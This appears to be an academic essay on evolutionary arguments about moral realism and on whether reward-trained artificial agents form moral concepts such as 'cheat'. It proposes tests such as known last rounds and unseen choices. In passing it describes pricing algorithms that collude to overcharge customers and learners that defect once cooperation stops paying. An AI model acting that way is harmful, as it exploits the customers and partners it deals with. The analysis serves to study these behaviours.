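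Gauthier tried to show that a rational person would choose to be disposed to cooperate, and MacIntosh objected that keeping the disposition may stop being rational once it has brought its benefits. Sterelny and Fraser avoid the objection because they don't try to prove that each moral act is rational. They claim that selection and upbringing give people moral commitments because calculating their interests every time would usually serve them worse. They admit that acting morally is sometimes against a person's interest.

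An artificial agent could have a ballistic commitment. Weis and colleagues trained two kinds of agent. The forecasting kind constantly recalculates, while the network-only kind might have a fixed policy of cooperating. But further training may change a policy that is fixed during play, so whether an agent's commitment is ballistic can depend on whether anyone is still training it.

### Folk astronomy and partial vindication

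Sterelny and Fraser think moral belief is similar to ancient astronomy. Astronomers around the ancient Mediterranean got almost all of their general theory wrong. They thought the sun was a planet and the earth wasn't. Yet people used their knowledge of the sky to navigate and keep track of the seasons. In Sterelny and Fraser's view, people often have false ideas about what morality is and where it comes from, but they can still recognise and respond to real features of their social world.

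A belief can be useful without tracking any facts. On some accounts, religion helps people cooperate because they believe a god is watching them. If so, other details, such as whether a doorman guards heaven or someone weighs the dead person's heart against a feather, make no difference to cooperation. The details of ancient astronomy did matter, because if the days had lengthened at a different time of year, people would have noticed, and any calendar that ignored the change would have failed.

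An in-between case is the taboo among some Amazonian peoples against pregnant women eating fish that eat other fish. These fish contain high levels of toxins, so the taboo protects the women, but only against this one danger. Sterelny and Fraser imagine that the people could also detect the toxin in other baked foods by its colour, and always avoided it. Their belief in a taboo would be just as mistaken, but their practice would respond much more flexibly to a real danger. Sterelny and Fraser think such flexibility is a good sign that people are tracking something.

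The same test applies to a learned concept. Suppose an agent refuses any share below 5 because 5 was half the surplus in all its training games. If it still demands 5 when the surplus is 6, it has something like the original taboo. If it adjusts its demands so that cooperation continues in games with new surpluses and partners, it is tracking something about how to divide gains.

Sterelny and Fraser claim only a partial vindication of morality, because of its history. Moral norms help people coordinate and show which group someone belongs to, and a false norm can do both. Powerful people also influence what others think is right. Sterelny and Fraser suggest that moral thought may have tracked good norms better among small bands of foragers than in the first states, where elites had more control. They expect some common moral beliefs to be true and others to be prejudices or tools of exploitation.

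### Whether this is the realism that Street attacks

Street anticipated a reply from naturalists, and she grants that if facts about value are natural facts, like facts about fires and cliffs, selection could have equipped us to notice them. But she asks how naturalists know which natural facts are the facts about value. Suppose one naturalist says that the good is whatever sustains cooperation and another says that it is whatever makes people happy. To decide between them, we would consult our judgements about particular cases, such as the judgement that Hitler was depraved. Selection has influenced those judgements too, so her dilemma applies to them as well. And it's even harder to believe that our ancestors had more children because they knew which natural facts were identical with goodness.

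Sterelny and Fraser pick out facts about cooperation because they think moral thought evolved partly to respond to these facts, and because responding to them explains why moral thought is useful. Their argument is empirical and doesn't depend on a prior judgement about what is good. But it concerns what moral thought has been about, and someone could accept it and still ask why she should do what sustains cooperation.

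David Copp made the best-known naturalist reply to Street. On his society-centred theory, a moral claim is true when the moral code that would best serve the society's needs includes a matching rule. A society needs its members to cooperate and live in reasonable harmony, and needs peaceful relations with its neighbours. So "promises are binding" is true if the code that would best serve these needs includes a rule to keep promises. In *Varieties of Moral Naturalism*, Copp (2012) counts moral naturalism as a kind of moral realism and says that the normativity of moral facts, meaning their power to guide action, is a natural feature of those facts.

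In *Darwinian Skepticism about Moral Realism* (2008), Copp argued that if his theory is true, selection could have brought our moral beliefs fairly close to the truth, because it favoured tendencies that also help societies meet their needs. He called this "quasi-tracking". Selection only had to give people moral beliefs that were close enough to the truth for reasoning to correct. For example, people who began by keeping promises only to their neighbours could work out from experience that their society does better if they also keep promises to strangers.

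Street answered that Copp's view isn't the normative realism she had attacked, which holds that some facts about what we have reason to do don't depend on what we care about. A woman might agree that the best code for her society requires her to keep her promises, and still ask whether she has any reason to follow it. Copp's theory of moral truth doesn't by itself imply that she does. Street has no objection if the woman's reason depends on what she cares about, but if she is supposed to have a reason regardless, Street can ask how natural selection could have led people to know that.

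This answer requires both sides to concede something. Copp's facts about the best code don't depend on anyone's opinion of them, so Street has to allow that a view can be realist about morality in one ordinary sense and still escape her dilemma. Koon also sets aside the theories of Copp and of Sterelny and Fraser because it is unclear whether they are realist. But the naturalist escapes the dilemma by claiming less than many realists want, since the moral facts the naturalist describes may give some people no reason to act.

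*Darwinian Normative Skepticism* raises a further problem about the claim that selection gave us reliable moral beliefs. It distinguishes selection for reliable dispositions, which naturalists claim, from selection of dispositions that are in fact reliable. A sieve that lets only small balls through selects for size. If all the small balls are green, it also selects green balls, but they get through because they are small. The paper finds both responses to Street problematic. Sterelny and Fraser need selection for reliability, so they must show that people prospered because they recognised which norms supported cooperation, not just because they happened to follow them.

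### Morality as cooperation

Oliver Scott Curry defends a broader theory that he calls morality as cooperation. Sterelny and Fraser write about norms in general, whereas Curry uses game theory to distinguish several problems of cooperation and predicts that people will regard the solution to each as morally good. He lists seven such solutions: helping relatives, being loyal to one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting what others already possess. He includes bravery and deference because when two rivals display their strength and the weaker gives way, both avoid the harm of a fight.

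Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse tested the prediction in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), using ethnographers' written records of 60 societies. They found 962 cases where they could tell how people judged one of the seven kinds of behaviour, and in 961 of them people judged it to be good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people could admire someone for stealing openly because it showed that others didn't intimidate him.

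This is good evidence that people widely approve of cooperation, but weaker evidence that morality consists of cooperation. The researchers looked for cooperative behaviour and asked how people judged it, but didn't set out to count what else people moralise. Levy and Levy describe studies by Jonathan Haidt and colleagues in which Brazilians thought it immoral for a man to have sex with a dead chicken before cooking it, though it is hard to see what problem of cooperation this affects. Sterelny and Fraser can accept such cases more easily, since they expect different parts of moral thought to have different origins.

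An agent trained on payoffs from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma alone has faced only one of the seven problems on Curry's list. If it reciprocates, it has learned a solution to that problem, but it may have learned nothing about disputed property or when to give way.

John Collier and Michael Stingl take the realist conclusion further in *Evolutionary Moral Realism* (2020), arguing that moral values belong to the natural world of social animals and don't begin with human moral thought. If so, a population of artificial agents might also have moral facts before any agent had a concept for them. These facts might differ from ours. For example, agents that could inspect one another's programs before every deal would have much less need for norms about gossip and reputation.

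### Raiders and outsiders

A band of raiders may cooperate very well, sharing the loot equally, keeping their promises to one another and punishing anyone who holds back in a fight. If a norm of raiding the next valley adds to their gains and nobody can stop them, that norm seems to belong to a near-optimal set of norms for the band, but few people would call it a moral truth.

A naturalist can reply that we should count everyone affected. Suppose a raid gains the band 20 and costs its neighbours 40, while trade would gain each side 15. Together, the two groups lose 20 from raiding and gain 30 from trading, so a norm of trading is better for them as a whole. It is also better for the raiders themselves if they can expect reprisals that cost them more than 5. But if the neighbours are too weak to strike back, raiding is still better for the raiders, and facts about cooperation don't settle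 whether we should consider the raiders alone or both groups. Copp's theory sensibly includes a society's need for peaceful relations with its neighbours, but a strong society can often mistreat a weak one without endangering itself.

A similar problem arises inside the group. Suppose the three strongest families on the lake keep the best spots but let the others catch more than before. The three get 21 each and the other seven get 5 each, which again totals 98. Every family catches more than the 4 it would catch alone, so each has some incentive to continue. Sterelny and Fraser say that the gains must be "appropriately distributed", and they explain in their summary that norms are stable when they are fair enough to give almost everyone an incentive to cooperate. The unequal arrangement may meet that standard, and it produces more fish than taking turns.

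They could answer that such arrangements are less stable than they look, because the seven families may resent the three and outnumber them. This will often be true, but it depends on the balance of power, as Binmore's account of fairness does, and it does not apply to powerless partners, whose resentment threatens no one. If the unequal arrangement is unfair even when it is stable, then at least one moral truth is not a truth about stable cooperation.

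Sterelny and Fraser are willing to revise ordinary opinion about enjoying other people's pain. They allow that such enjoyment might be part of an optimal set of norms if it helped recruit people to punish bullies and free riders. It might then be appropriate to enjoy the suffering of those who deserve it. Someone who thinks gloating is wrong even when it deters bullies will take this as a reason to reject the theory.

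The colluding pricing algorithms described earlier resemble the raiders. Defenders of a theory based on cooperation can condemn the algorithms by counting their customers, but they need a reason to count customers that doesn't depend on what customers can do to the algorithms.

### Whether facts about cooperation give reasons

Hume's sensible knave could agree with everything in Sterelny and Fraser's paper and still make exceptions for himself. He accepts their explanation of moral behaviour but asks what justifies morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* points out that moral philosophers who ask where morality comes from are usually asking what justifies it, whereas biologists want to explain moral behaviour.

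Sterelny and Fraser don't claim to have an answer that would satisfy the knave. They say that moral facts motivate people only because of how people are built, so a creature built differently might recognise the same facts without being motivated by them. They think that objective moral authority, if it is anything, is ballistic commitment. The knave lacks that commitment, at least on the occasions when he cheats.

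A debunker like Joyce would say that this gives up on morality, because people ordinarily think that moral requirements bind everyone, regardless of what they want. Sterelny and Fraser can reply that people may be wrong about this without being wrong about everything, as ancient astronomers were about the planets. They discuss the possibility that the ordinary concept of a moral norm includes an overriding reason to obey it. If that feature were essential and nothing had it, there would strictly be no moral facts, but there could still be facts very like them.

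Some of this disagreement is only about the word "moral". Both sides could agree that certain norms sustain cooperation and that a knave may have no reason to follow them, yet disagree about whether sustaining cooperation is enough for moral facts. But whether the knave has a reason also matters in practice. People who believe they would have a reason to be honest even if they stopped caring about honesty will want to know whether they are mistaken. The answer matters to naturalists too. Copp accepts in *Morality in a Natural World* (2007) that we should abandon naturalism if someone proved that it couldn't account for the normativity of moral thought.

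The naturalist has a better reply to most people than to the knave. Most of us want to live among people we can trust, and we care about at least some of those we would cheat. Facts about what sustains cooperation therefore give us reasons, just as facts about nutrition give reasons to anyone who wants to stay healthy. These reasons depend on what we care about, which Street accepts but Kant would reject.

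### Doubts about the evolutionary premise

Levy and Levy question whether natural selection explains morality in the way Joyce and Street suppose. Against Joyce, they point out that people have to resist temptation in many situations unrelated to cooperation. Someone who should be storing food for the winter may want to rest instead. If selection produced moral judgements to overcome temptation, it could have produced judgements about prudence for the same purpose. Joyce's argument would then threaten beliefs about what is prudent, and perhaps also beliefs about what the evidence supports. He needs beliefs about what the evidence supports to argue for anything.

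Levy and Levy also doubt that people have a distinct moral sense. Joyce relies on the psychologist Elliot Turiel, who found that American children of about three distinguish moral rules from mere conventions. Later studies found that the line between the two varies considerably between cultures, and some found that children didn't draw it until much later, even in their late teens. Brain imaging studies also haven't found an area that is active in all moral judgements and only in them. The imaging results are weaker evidence because selection could have put existing mechanisms to a new use, as Levy and Levy acknowledge.

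Their main objection to Street is that most scientists and philosophers who study the question think culture has influenced the content of moral norms far more than biology has. Attitudes to slavery and the position of women have changed within a few centuries, much too fast for natural selection. They also suspect that Street chose her examples to suit her argument. Many people believe we should protect future generations, and it is hard to see how this belief would have helped anyone reproduce. Almost every society restricts harming others, but societies disagree about whom one may harm and when. If they share only a vague rule against harming people indiscriminately, that rule may be what Dennett calls a "good trick", a solution that intelligent creatures would find for themselves, like covering one's head in the sun.

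A debunker can reply that the argument is conditional. Street herself says that realism is in trouble if the evolutionary facts are roughly as she describes. Levy and Levy agree that one can argue this way, but think it makes the threat to realism much less urgent. A debunker could also replace biological evolution with cultural evolution, since societies may keep norms because they hold people together and not because they are true. Levy and Levy tentatively doubt that any alternative of this kind would serve Joyce's or Street's purpose. Koon, however, argues that debunking can succeed even if the brain has no specialised moral faculty. The cultural version seems harder to defend in one way, because people have also changed their norms by arguing about them, and a realist can say that argument sometimes leads to the truth.

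These doubts are less of a problem for Sterelny and Fraser, who already give culture a large role in the history of morality and expect many moral opinions to be wrong. But if most of the variation in moral norms were unrelated to what makes cooperation succeed, they would have to say that moral thought tracks the facts very poorly.

Levy and Levy also object to Street that biologists' models of reciprocity explain why creatures return favours without describing what the creatures think or want. A bat that feeds a roostmate may have no idea of a debt. The objection also applies to artificial agents. A complete record of an agent's rewards may explain why it stopped cooperating with a partner who cheated, without showing whether it has a concept of cheating or what that concept includes.

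## What makes a learned concept a moral concept

An agent with no language might keep one yes-or-no variable for each partner. The variable starts at "no" and switches to "yes" when the partner defects in a round where the agent cooperated. From then on, the agent defects against that partner. A researcher who looked inside the agent would probably label the variable "this partner cheated", but "stop cooperating here" would describe what it does just as well. Whether the variable is a moral concept depends on the criteria used. Philosophers have considered which cases a concept applies to, how it is connected to ideas such as blame and desert, whether it motivates, and what it refers to.

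### Sorting the same cases

On the simplest criterion, a learned concept is moral if it sorts cases the way a human moral concept does. The agent does well by this criterion in its training game, where every partner it marks as a cheat really did defect against a cooperator. But if each of a partner's moves has a 5 per cent chance of going wrong, a partner who always means to cooperate will sometimes defect by accident. Most people would excuse this, but the agent has a 64 per cent chance of marking that partner as a cheat within twenty rounds.

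More training would help with accidents, since forgiving them often increases the agent's reward. The agent can learn a moral distinction from reward when the distinction helps it predict what a partner will do next. Other distinctions are harder to learn this way. Ernst (2005), in *Robustness and Conceptual Analysis in Evolutionary Game Theory*, points out that two people can cooperate in something unjust. Suppose the agent and its partner are sellers who collude like the pricing algorithms described earlier, and the partner leaves the arrangement and charges customers less. The agent will classify the partner as a cheat, and nothing in its reward will correct that judgment, although most people would say the partner had stopped doing wrong.

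The variable picks out roughly the same acts as "cheated me", but only in a narrow range of games. Picking out the right acts can't be the whole test of a moral concept, though, since a category that meant only "likely to lose me partners" could pick out the same acts as "wrong". People can also have a moral concept and misapply it, like a slave-owner who thought it wrong to steal a horse but acceptable to own a man.

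### Blame, desert and guilt

Another approach is to ask what role a concept has in someone's thinking. Joyce's account of moral judgement is one of the most detailed of this kind. He sums it up in seven points, according to *The Evolution of Morality*, Metapsychology's review of his book. Roughly, a moral judgement expresses both a belief and an attitude such as approval or contempt. It gives people something to take into account whatever their interests are, they can't opt out of it, and it doesn't depend on mere convention. It mainly concerns how people treat one another, it implies that they can deserve reward or punishment, and guilt helps to enforce it.

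The agent's variable concerns how someone treated the agent, so it has at least one of these marks. It would have Joyce's mark, inescapability, only if the agent represented its partner as bound to cooperate even when defecting suited the partner better. The agent does withdraw cooperation regardless of anything else, but only because nothing else affects the withdrawal. A knee-jerk reflex also happens regardless of what the person wants, and nobody thinks of it as a demand.

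The variable doesn't depend on what a partner deserves either. If one partner fails to cooperate because it has run out of resources and another because it prefers to keep them, the agent loses the same amount each time and marks both as uncooperative. A woman might stop lending money to two friends who never repay her, but she will be angry only with the one who had the money.

The agent also has nothing like guilt, because it has no variable that represents itself. *Mysteries of morality* (DeScioli and Kurzban, 2009) criticizes evolutionary theories for concentrating on conscience, which regulates one's own conduct, and neglecting the condemnation of others. This agent has no conscience, and the closest it comes to condemnation is responding to partners who defect against it, but it doesn't react when they cheat anyone else.

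Joyce would exclude the agent for a simpler reason. According to Protevi's *Study questions for Richard Joyce, The Evolution of Morality*, Joyce thinks that moral concepts require language. On this view, chimpanzees have aversions and inhibitions but no thoughts about transgressions or deserved punishments. A chimpanzee may expect its companion to share, as we might expect a bus to have arrived by now, but it does not believe that its companion ought to share.

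By Joyce's standard the variable is clearly not a moral concept, but the standard may exclude too much. Stich (2008), in *Some Questions About The Evolution of Morality*, asks what evidence there is that people in very different cultures make judgements as rich as Joyce describes. Joyce cites moral precepts in the epic of Gilgamesh, but Stich replies that we know almost nothing about the linguistic conventions of the people who produced it. He suspects that such judgements occur only in recent Western and Western-influenced societies. If he is right, anyone who requires every mark Joyce lists will have to deny that many people, as well as the agent, have moral concepts.

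D'Arms (2000), in *When evolutionary game theory explains morality, what does it explain?*, considers what he calls a sanction-based conception of morality, on which to think an act wrong is to think that it warrants a sanction, such as other people's anger or the wrongdoer's own guilt. This is less demanding than Joyce's list, and the agent comes closer to meeting it. Its withdrawal functions as a sanction, since it cuts a former cooperator's payoff from 3 a round to 1, but nothing in the agent represents that sanction as warranted. The agent resembles a lender who avoids a bad debtor only to protect himself, rather than a judge who fines the debtor and thinks he deserves it.

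### Whether game-theoretic models explain morality

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population. In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), Brian Skyrms used a game called Divide-the-Cake, in which two players each demand some of a cake's ten slices. If the demands total ten or fewer, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise neither gets anything. Strategies that do better than average become more common.

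Most populations end up with everyone demanding half, but some settle into a mix of unequal demands. Suppose three players in seven demand 3 slices and the rest demand 7. Both kinds average 3 slices, while a newcomer who demands 5 averages only about 2.1, so demanding half can't spread. Arnon Levy recounts in *Game Theory, Indirect Modeling and the Origins of Morality* that these unequal mixes disappeared when Skyrms made players more likely to meet others with the same strategy. Skyrms thought this might begin to explain where our concept of justice comes from.

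Kitcher (1999), in *Games Social Animals Play*, doubts that the model explains a concept. In a population where everyone else demands half, a greedy mutant that demands 7 gets nothing and dies out. The model explains this outcome, but it gives the others no reason to resent the mutant for demanding more than its share, rather than treat it like any other competitor. Kitcher grants that showing how fair behaviour can survive natural selection is important, but he thinks this leaves out the "superstructure of concepts and principles" that people use to judge such behaviour.

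D'Arms adds that if the model fully explained fairness, people who demanded too much would have no need to feel guilty, because "recognition of the lost returns should suffice" (quoted in Volkov 2026, *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*). Since guilt does help to keep people fair, the model must leave out part of what sustains fairness.

Even choosing a game requires some idea of what fairness is. Ernst proposes that a game can model fairness only if greedy players might reach an unfair outcome and a different, fair outcome is Pareto-optimal. The Prisoner's Dilemma and Divide-the-Cake qualify. A 7/3 split of the cake is Pareto-optimal because it uses the whole cake, though Ernst takes the equal split to be the only Pareto-optimal division. The conditions therefore don't determine which outcome is fair. The modeller has to decide that, just as the researcher chose the label for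 the agent's variable.

Harms and Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution of Moral Norms*, accept that explaining morality takes more than explaining behaviour. They want to explain how people came to follow norms, then how they came to enforce them, and finally how moral language began. For moral language, they start with animal signals. A vervet monkey's alarm call both describes and commands, since it indicates a predator and directs the other monkeys to escape. Harms suggests that moral norms, in the sense that interests philosophers, emerge when a signal like this controls the enforcement of a cooperative convention. A signal for cheating would be true when someone had broken the convention, and it would direct others to punish the cheat. In time, individuals could internalize such a signal.

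The agent's variable looks very much like this internal signal. It is "yes" only for partners who defected against a cooperator, and it directs the agent to withdraw. But Harms and Skyrms also say that a beaver isn't wrong to ignore a warning slap of the tail. On their account, a signal that both describes and directs is normative only if it also concerns a convention. An animal that finds a berry patch empty and leaves may have an internal state that describes the patch and directs the animal to go elsewhere, but no convention has been broken. To distinguish the agent's variable from this state, one would have to show that it responds to broken conventions and not just to disappointing results.

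J. McKenzie Alexander, who built many models of this kind, came to think that none could explain morality. According to Volkov, he argued that a model will fit creatures who only behave as if they were punishing anyone, however much psychology the modeller adds. Volkov illustrates the worry with a world whose inhabitants behave like moral people, but out of expedience. Every morning they remind themselves to punish unfair sharing because doing so maximises their success.

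Volkov replies by choosing a specific theory of morality, emotionism, and seeing whether a model can include what it requires. Emotionism holds that moral concepts are essentially tied to emotions. Following many psychologists, he defines an emotion by what sets it off and what it inclines someone to do. For example, another person's unfair or threatening behaviour sets off anger, which inclines the angry person to correct that behaviour. An agent is moral in this sense if such a mechanism influences its choices, even if it doesn't always determine them.

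He sketches a model in which 200 agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours on a network. Unemotional agents copy strategies that earn more. Emotional agents suffer an extra loss when a partner defects against them, and may then punish the partner. Punishing lowers their material payoff but brings them satisfaction. If it lowers the payoff by 1 and the satisfaction is worth 2, for example, the agent is 1 better off by its own reckoning. Emotional agents also start defecting only if the gain is greater than their aversion to it.

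Some of the stable populations in the simulations mixed emotional and unemotional cooperators. In others, every agent was emotional, but some cooperated and some defected. Volkov counts only the all-emotional populations as completely moral, despite their defectors, because every member has the emotional mechanism. In the mixed populations, some members cooperate without it.

This is a good answer to Alexander's claim that no model could ever include what matters, since one counterexample is enough. Volkov doesn't claim to have shown that emotionism is true, and he calls his own sketch of anger "woefully bad". He also leaves out what anger feels like, arguing that evolution can explain a trait only through its effects on behaviour. O'Connor's *Guilt, Games, and Evolution* (2016) takes a similar approach to guilt, which isn't itself a behaviour but can evolve because of the behaviour it causes.

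The criterion works less well as a test for artificial agents, because its minimum requirements are unclear. The agent's variable responds to another's conduct and leads to a response that may correct it, but the same is true of a computer that fines people for returning library books late. Volkov thinks that as a mechanism becomes more complex and realistic, it becomes less plausible to say that it merely follows a script. But pricing software can be very complicated without being angry. A better reason to speak of anger in his model is that an agent can be angry and still not punish because the drawbacks are too great. In the agent described here, no other influence competes with the variable, so the agent is a borderline case on Volkov's criterion. It would meet the criterion more clearly if being cheated were one of several influences on its choice.

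### Having the concept without caring

Many philosophers think that a moral concept must motivate action. The variable moves the agent to act without any forecast of reward, so it meets this requirement in a thin sense, but so would a habit. If a moral concept must also be able to outweigh reward, the requirement is harder to meet. The agent never weighs the variable against reward, so nothing in the agent's construction shows that the variable could outweigh it.

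Philosophers also disagree about whether someone can have a moral concept and not care about acting on it. Internalists hold that a person who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have some motive to avoid it, at least under normal conditions. Externalists think she might have none. Hume's knave seems to support the externalists. An internalist can reply that when the knave calls something unjust, he means only that other people call it unjust. This reply isn't very convincing, since the knave can work out for himself which new schemes would be unjust.

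Stich gives some psychological grounds for separating judgement from motivation. He and Chandra Sripada developed a model in which people pick up the norms that others around them enforce. Once people have stored a norm, they are motivated to follow it for its own sake and to punish those who don't. The model also allows for moral judgements that come from explicit reasoning and may involve neither the stored norms nor the emotions. Stich notes that these judgements would not bring the same motivation. If people do make them, then people can judge without caring, although the evidence, from brain imaging of responses to moral dilemmas, was still changing when he wrote.

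However, externalism helps the agent less than it helps the knave. The knave learned about injustice from people who resented it, and his word means the same as theirs even if he feels nothing. If nobody had ever cared about injustice, it is hard to see what would make the word a moral one. The agent didn't learn its variable from anyone who cared. If being cheated matters to the agent only because it affects reward, there is no wider practice that could give the variable a moral meaning. An artificial agent that had learned the word "cheat" from human writing would be more like the knave.

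### Referring to the same property

On Richard Boyd's theory of reference, two users can share a concept even if they feel and believe very different things. People referred to H₂O as "water" long before they knew any chemistry, because H₂O filled their rivers and shaped how they used the word. In *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), Boyd argues that moral terms work in much the same way. A term refers to the property that causally regulates its use, so that what people say with the term tends to become more nearly true of that property over time. He suggests that "good" refers to a cluster of things, such as friendship and cooperative effort, that meet important human needs and tend to support one another.

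On Boyd's view, our word "cheat" and the agent's variable refer to the same thing if betrayal of a cooperator regulates the use of both. The agent's lack of anger would not change this, just as an ancient sailor's ignorance of chemistry did not stop him from referring to water. A naturalist who identifies moral facts with facts about cooperation could then say that the variable tracks a moral fact.

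But further training may make the variable track a different property. The agent is rewarded for marking partners it doesn't benefit from cooperating with, and these aren't always the ones who cheat. Suppose a partner cheats in one round out of ten, and retaliating would not change this. The agent still averages 2.7 a round by cooperating, compared with 1 under mutual defection, so it does better if it leaves this partner unmarked. It also does better if it marks a partner who has no resources left to offer. On Boyd's theory, the variable would then refer to partners the agent doesn't benefit from cooperating with, even if in the original games these were always cheats.

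Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons reject this approach to moral terms in *New Wave Moral Realism Meets Moral Twin Earth* (1991). Their argument adapts Hilary Putnam's story about a planet just like Earth except that its rivers contain a different liquid, which people there call "water". Most philosophers conclude that the word means something different there, so a visitor from Earth who said "there is no water here" would not really be disagreeing with the inhabitants.

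On Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" and "wrong" as we do, to decide how to act and to criticise one another, but a different property regulates their use. Suppose the property is having the best consequences on Earth and conforming to certain duties on Moral Twin Earth, perhaps because people there feel guilt more readily and sympathy less. A visitor from Earth says it would be right to kill one person to save five, and her host says it would be wrong. If Boyd is right, they are talking about different things, but they seem to disagree. Horgan and Timmons conclude that causal regulation doesn't fix what moral terms mean.

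Janice Dowell replied in 2016 that English speakers have no special insight into the words of an imaginary language, so their sense that the two disagree is weak evidence. This is a fair objection to relying on the story alone. But a real committed utilitarian and a real committed Kantian may also use "wrong" in response to different considerations, and few people would say they are merely talking past each other.

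A shared property doesn't seem to be enough for a shared moral concept either. An insurance company's program may flag customers who lie on their claims, and lying may regulate the flag as closely as it regulates our word "liar". If the company uses the flag only to set premiums, the flag is hardly a moral concept. So even if the agent's variable referred to cheating, we would still have to ask what role the variable has.

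### Components and precursors

The variable has some features of a moral concept and lacks others, so it might be called partly moral. The primatologist Frans de Waal encourages this answer in *Natural normativity* (2014). He defines normativity as adherence to an ideal or standard, and thinks there is ample evidence of it in how animals treat their social relationships. Protevi reports that de Waal distinguishes regularities in behaviour from rules that animals respect because others actively reinforce them. Two agents that keep each other cooperating by retaliating already have such a rule.

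The danger is that almost anything can count as partly moral. Memory is necessary for holding a grudge, but nobody would call it a third of a moral concept. A graded answer has to specify what is missing and how anyone could tell if an agent acquired it. For the agent described here, the additions might be these:

| Addition to the agent's concept | Behaviour that would be evidence of it |
|---|---|
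| It applies to those who cheat others | The agent turns down a profitable partner that cheated a stranger, though it expects the partner to treat it well |
| It applies to the agent itself | The agent makes up for a loss it caused, even when the victim can't tell who caused it |
| It allows for excuses | The agent treats a partner that couldn't cooperate better than one that wouldn't, though both are equally likely to defect again |
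| It treats sanctions as warranted | The agent stops punishing when the penalty fits the offence, even if punishing for longer would pay better |

In each case an agent concerned only with self-protection would act differently, so the behaviour would be evidence of something more, though a habit carried over from training could still produce it. Training on payoff might favour some of these additions. Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018), in *When it's Good to Feel Bad*, model players who make mistakes in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and can apologise, and study when guilt would benefit a player by making apologies more trustworthy or more costly. Stich asks Joyce how guilt can motivate good conduct if people usually feel it only after doing wrong, and Rosenstock and O'Connor's model suggests that it can motivate them to repair the damage.

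It also matters whether the variable is supposed to be a component of a moral concept or a precursor of one. A component is part of the concept, whereas a precursor develops into the concept without remaining part of it. Researchers could test whether the variable is a component by training two agents, only one of which already had the variable, to recognise cheating between strangers. If the agent with the variable learned faster, and lost the new ability when researchers disabled the variable, the new concept would contain it. If the variable made no difference, calling it a precursor would mean only that it came first.

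Joyce might reject the graded answer. According to Protevi, he considers moral judgement a holistic process that people are unlikely to learn piece by piece. Blaming someone involves thinking that she owed something, and thinking that she owed it may partly mean thinking that others could rightly blame her for withholding it. If these ideas come only as a set, an agent cannot have part of a moral concept. Experiments could challenge this view if agents acquired the additions one at a time and each changed their behaviour as expected. But a holist could still say that none of the additions was moral until the rest were there.

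An agent with every addition in the table could still have the same failing as the seller in the price-fixing arrangement. It might condemn sellers who undercut their partners, excuse those who did so by accident, and compensate its partners for its own lapses, yet never consider it wrong to overcharge customers.

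## What artificial agents do when cooperation stops paying

Much of the behaviour that would be evidence of a moral concept requires an agent to give up reward and get nothing back. For example, an agent might make up for a loss it caused even though the victim can't tell who caused it. An obvious test is therefore to remove the incentive to cooperate and see what the agent does. Researchers can do this by telling the agent which round is the last, hiding its choice from its partner, or giving it a partner who can't retaliate.

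### What each position predicts

None of the philosophers discussed so far proposed these tests for artificial agents, but their accounts describe agents that would respond to them differently:

| Kind of agent | Known last round | Choice the partner never sees | Partner who can't retaliate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward maximizer | Defects | Defects | Takes everything |
| Gauthier's constrained maximizer | Cooperates with a like-minded partner | Keeps a fair agreement with a like-minded partner | Takes everything |
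| Binmore's player with a habit of fairness | Cooperates at first, then stops | Cooperates at first, then stops | Shares at first, then stops |
| Someone who acts from duty, in Kant's sense | Cooperates | Cooperates | Shares |
| Sterelny and Fraser's agent with a ballistic commitment | Cooperates | Cooperates | Shares if its norms cover such partners |

Gauthier would expect most payoff-trained agents to act like straightforward maximizers, with the exception of agents whose training partners could read their dispositions. Binmore would expect any habit of fairness to fade with experience, and he wouldn't hold this against the agents, since he thinks the same happens to people in laboratory games. Sterelny and Fraser can allow that training on payoff sometimes produces a commitment that holds during play, even if more training would change it. Kant and Prichard are concerned with motives,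 so for them an agent that passed every test might still be acting for the wrong reason.

Street and Joyce make no distinctive prediction about behaviour. They would expect an agent's categories to follow its reward if training continued, but they could also explain, without appealing to moral truth, why an agent went on cooperating. The tests can therefore provide evidence about an agent's concepts and motives, but not about whether there are moral facts.

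A fading habit and a lasting commitment can look alike for some time. The Q-learner described earlier eventually defects once it has a marker for the last round, but how soon depends on its learning rule. Suppose its partner retaliates permanently, and its estimates for the last round start at their old values, 30 for cooperating and 14 for defecting. Each time it cooperates in a last round, it receives 3, and its estimate for cooperating moves a tenth of the way towards 3. It will cooperate in nine last rounds before defecting looks better. If the estimate moves only a hundredth of the way each time, the learner will cooperate in 90. The second learner cooperates for longer because it learns more slowly, not because it is more loyal to its partner.

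### Why steady cooperation doesn't separate the predictions

Every agent in the table would cooperate in ordinary rounds with that same partner. The straightforward maximizer would do so because it benefits from cooperating, and the others would also have their own reasons.

Observing more ordinary rounds doesn't help distinguish a strategist from an agent committed to fairness. Suppose a researcher thinks an agent is equally likely to be either, and that both kinds cooperate in 99 per cent of ordinary rounds. After a thousand rounds of cooperation, the odds are still even. Now suppose that in a known last round a strategist would cooperate 5 per cent of the time, by mistake, and a committed agent 90 per cent of the time. If the agent cooperates in that round, the odds become 18 to 1 in favour of commitment.

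This calculation leaves out an agent that cooperates because it doesn't understand that this is the last round. Such an agent would also cooperate almost every time, so the result means little unless the researcher has separate evidence that the agent understood its situation.

### Learners rewarded only for their own payoff

Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, trained a learner in a small society based on reputation. In each encounter, a donor chose how much to give, from nothing to a full gift. In most of the experiments, a full gift reduced the donor's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 10. The recipient then rated the donor, and the donor's future partners could see the rating. The learner's only reward was its own payoff, and it started with no information about what a high or low rating meant.

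Every agent in the society except the learner followed hard-coded rules. The training method gave the learner an advantage over ordinary learners, because it traced how each gift would change the learner's reputation and so what others would later give it. Three standard algorithms without this help ended up treating everyone alike in the settings where discriminating between partners earned the most reward.

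In one setting, the partners followed a norm called Stern Judging, which approves of helping people in good standing and refusing people in bad standing, and disapproves of the reverse. The learner came to favour highly rated recipients in all five runs when the method could use the partners' actual rules, and in seven of ten runs when it had to infer the rules from observation. In another setting, where the partners rated donors only by the size of their gifts, the learner gave almost the full amount to everyone. The reward was the same in both settings, but an observer might have thought the learner a strict judge of character in the first and selfless in the second.

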